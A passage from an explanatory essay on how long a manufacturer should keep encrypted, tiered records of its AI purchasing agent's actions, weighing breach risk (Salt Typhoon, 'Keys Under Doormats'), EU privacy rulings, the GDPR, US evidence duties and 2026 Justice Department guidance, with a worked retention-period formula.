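Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, broke into several American telephone companies. US law requires these companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-approved wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A foreign government can use such information to learn which of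 its spies the United States has discovered.

For agent records, this means the requests and approvals need as much protection as the payloads and access log. The panel should encrypt its files too, and delete them on a schedule.

### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

Fifteen computer scientists and security experts had warned about built-in access in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They were responding to proposals that technology companies should guarantee governments access to encrypted messages and devices. Their case rested on three technical objections:

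- Many secure systems delete the key to each message soon after using it, so a key stolen later can't open earlier messages. This property is called forward secrecy. Guaranteed access requires somebody to keep a key that still works.
- Access mechanisms make systems more complex, and each new feature may interact with others in ways that create security flaws.
- The keys that provide access become concentrated targets. A thief who takes them can read everything they open.

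They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that sells worldwide would face demands from many. Salt Typhoon is strong evidence for the third objection, because the hackers reached systems built to give the authorities access.

The argument applies less directly to agent records because the operator has already seen the plaintext, the readable version of the data. An end-to-end encrypted messaging service is designed never to have the plaintext, so adding an access key creates an opening where none existed. The manufacturer's agent, however, has to read the quotation to do its job, and without a seal, the quotation might stay readable in a database for years. Encrypting the payload under a split key is an improvement on that.

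Compared with deletion, however, all three objections apply. A private key that can open seven weeks of payloads is the opposite of forward secrecy. The recorder, key holders and emergency device add software that can fail, and a quorum's shares are worth stealing. The emergency keys described earlier come closer to forward secrecy because the device destroys them after two days. The manufacturer can do the same with the main key by creating a new key pair every month and destroying the old private key once all the payloads encrypted under it have expired. A thief could then open only payloads from the months whose private keys still exist.

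### The case for deletion

Once a payload is deleted, no thief, court or curious employee can read it, which is why the New York Times case didn't affect customers with zero data retention.

European judges have also found that storing people's data interferes with their privacy even if nobody looks at it. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep data about their customers' communications for six months to two years. It held that the duty to retain the data itself interfered with the right to private life, and that access by the authorities was a further interference. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it ruled against a German law with much shorter periods, four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other traffic data, because the law still covered nearly the whole population. The court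 also requires independent review before access, but that review does not make excessive retention lawful.

These rulings limit laws that force companies to keep data, so they don't directly forbid the manufacturer from keeping its own record. A 2024 ruling on French copyright enforcement is more favorable to tiered access. The court accepted that a state could require general retention of internet addresses to identify suspected offenders, provided that companies kept different categories of data strictly separate, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life.

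The GDPR applies to the manufacturer if its European staff or contacts appear in the record. Storing personal data counts as processing it, even if nobody opens the file, and Article 5 allows a company to keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. "It might be useful one day" is too vague a purpose. Settling disputes over orders is a better one, but it doesn't obviously justify keeping employees' unrelated messages for years.

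The regulation also generally lets a company keep data it needs for a legal claim, even if the person the data is about asks for it to be erased. Under Article 18, that person can sometimes ask for restriction instead, which is much like a seal. The company may store the data but otherwise use it only with the person's consent or for a few purposes, including legal claims.

Deletion can also hurt the innocent. If the manager approved 500 cartons and the agent correctly ordered 500, the record would clear them both, and without it the manufacturer might have to pay for 5,000. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit in an American court, it has to preserve relevant evidence. If it fails to take reasonable steps and the lost data is irreplaceable, a judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may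 tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company.

### The Justice Department's question

On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The guidance therefore covers a manufacturer with one AI purchasing agent as well as the large laboratories, and it gives both another reason to reconsider keeping no records.

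Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors in a memo to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and of what the AI system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that prosecutors should specifically examine whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks. They should also ask whether the company kept other evidence, whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

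The guidance is not a ban. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the department's assurance that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Prosecutors may still give a company credit for a sensible program that failed to prevent misconduct. But they consider such programs when deciding whether to charge a company, so its lawyers will probably take the questions seriously. It is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted data to comply with European privacy law.

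The manufacturer can give a good answer even if its model provider stores nothing. Zero data retention removes the provider's copy, but the manufacturer can still keep an encrypted copy of its own. If it also kept no payloads, event 418 would show only that the agent had called the ordering tool. That might be reasonable for an agent that suggests lunch menus, but it's hard to defend for one that spends money.

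### Setting a retention period for each tier

The manufacturer still has to decide how long to keep its own copy. One period for the whole record would either delete the quantities too early or keep the reasoning text too long. It can set a period for each tier by comparing what another month of storage would probably add to the evidence with the harm it might cause:

1. Look at past disputes to estimate how many concern one month's records and how long after the events they arise.
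2. Estimate how much each tier adds to a fair outcome when there is a dispute.
3. Multiply the monthly chance that the tier leaks by the harm it would do, including harm to outsiders.
4. Keep the tier until the expected benefit of another month falls below the expected cost.
5. Adjust the result to any legal minimum or maximum.

Suppose that each month's records lead to one dispute on average. Half of the disputes arise within two months, half of the remainder in the next two, and so on. The share still to come after t months is then 0.5^(t/2), and about 29.3% of those arise in the following month. If a tier is worth V in a dispute and costs C a month to hold, the manufacturer should keep it for another month when:

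0.293 × V × 0.5^(t/2) > C

For messages and documents, suppose that V is €2,000. A leak of one month's messages would do €200,000 of harm, and the chance of a leak is 0.1% a month, so C is €200. At the start of the fourth month, the expected benefit of keeping the messages is 0.293 × €2,000 × 0.354, or about €207, just above C. A month later it falls to €146, so the manufacturer should delete them after four months.

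The table applies this to all four tiers. The amounts are invented, and the last two columns assume that a seal with a split key reduces the chance of a leak by 90%.

| Tier | Value in a dispute | Monthly cost without a seal | Keep for | Monthly cost with a seal | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event records | €5,000 | €5 | 17 months | Not sealed | 17 months |
| Tool arguments | €5,000 | €20 | 13 months | €2 | 20 months |
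| Messages, documents and results | €2,000 | €200 | 4 months | €20 | 10 months |
| Reasoning text | €500 | €100 | 2 months | €10 | 8 months |

With the seal, the messages would still exist for about 97% of disputes, compared with 75% without it. The table also mistakenly has the tool arguments outlasting the event records needed to find them and check their hashes, which the formula doesn't reveal. The manufacturer should therefore keep the event records for 20 months too.

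A seal protects much less against courts than against thieves. Suppose half of the €200 monthly cost for messages comes from the risk of an over-broad court order. The seal then cuts only the other half, from €100 to €10, so the total is €110 and the right retention period falls from ten months to five. An operator that expects many lawsuits therefore has more reason to delete on schedule, as long as it sets the schedule before it has reason to expect a particular lawsuit.

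The estimates will be rough, and a few disputes may come much later than the formula predicts. In England, a company usually has six years to sue over a broken contract. The manufacturer could keep the tool arguments and approvals for its largest orders that long without also keeping a day's worth of staff messages. Under the GDPR, it also can't keep personal data merely because the calculation supports doing so. It has to show that each tier serves a real purpose, and it can use the calculation to help explain why the period isn't longer.

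When the supplier complains after seven weeks, all four tiers of events 412, 415 and 418 still exist under either schedule. The manufacturer should place a legal hold on them, which suspends deletion. Holding only these three events would be risky because a judge might later decide that others matter, but a hold on everything from that day would preserve rivals' prices for no clear reason. A sensible first step would be to hold all events involving this supplier and the day's event records, and to ask the supplier to agree to that scope in writing. The held payloads should stay sealed in a separate store, and the panel should review the hold every six months. The other payloads can expire on time, when the manufacturer destroys their keys.
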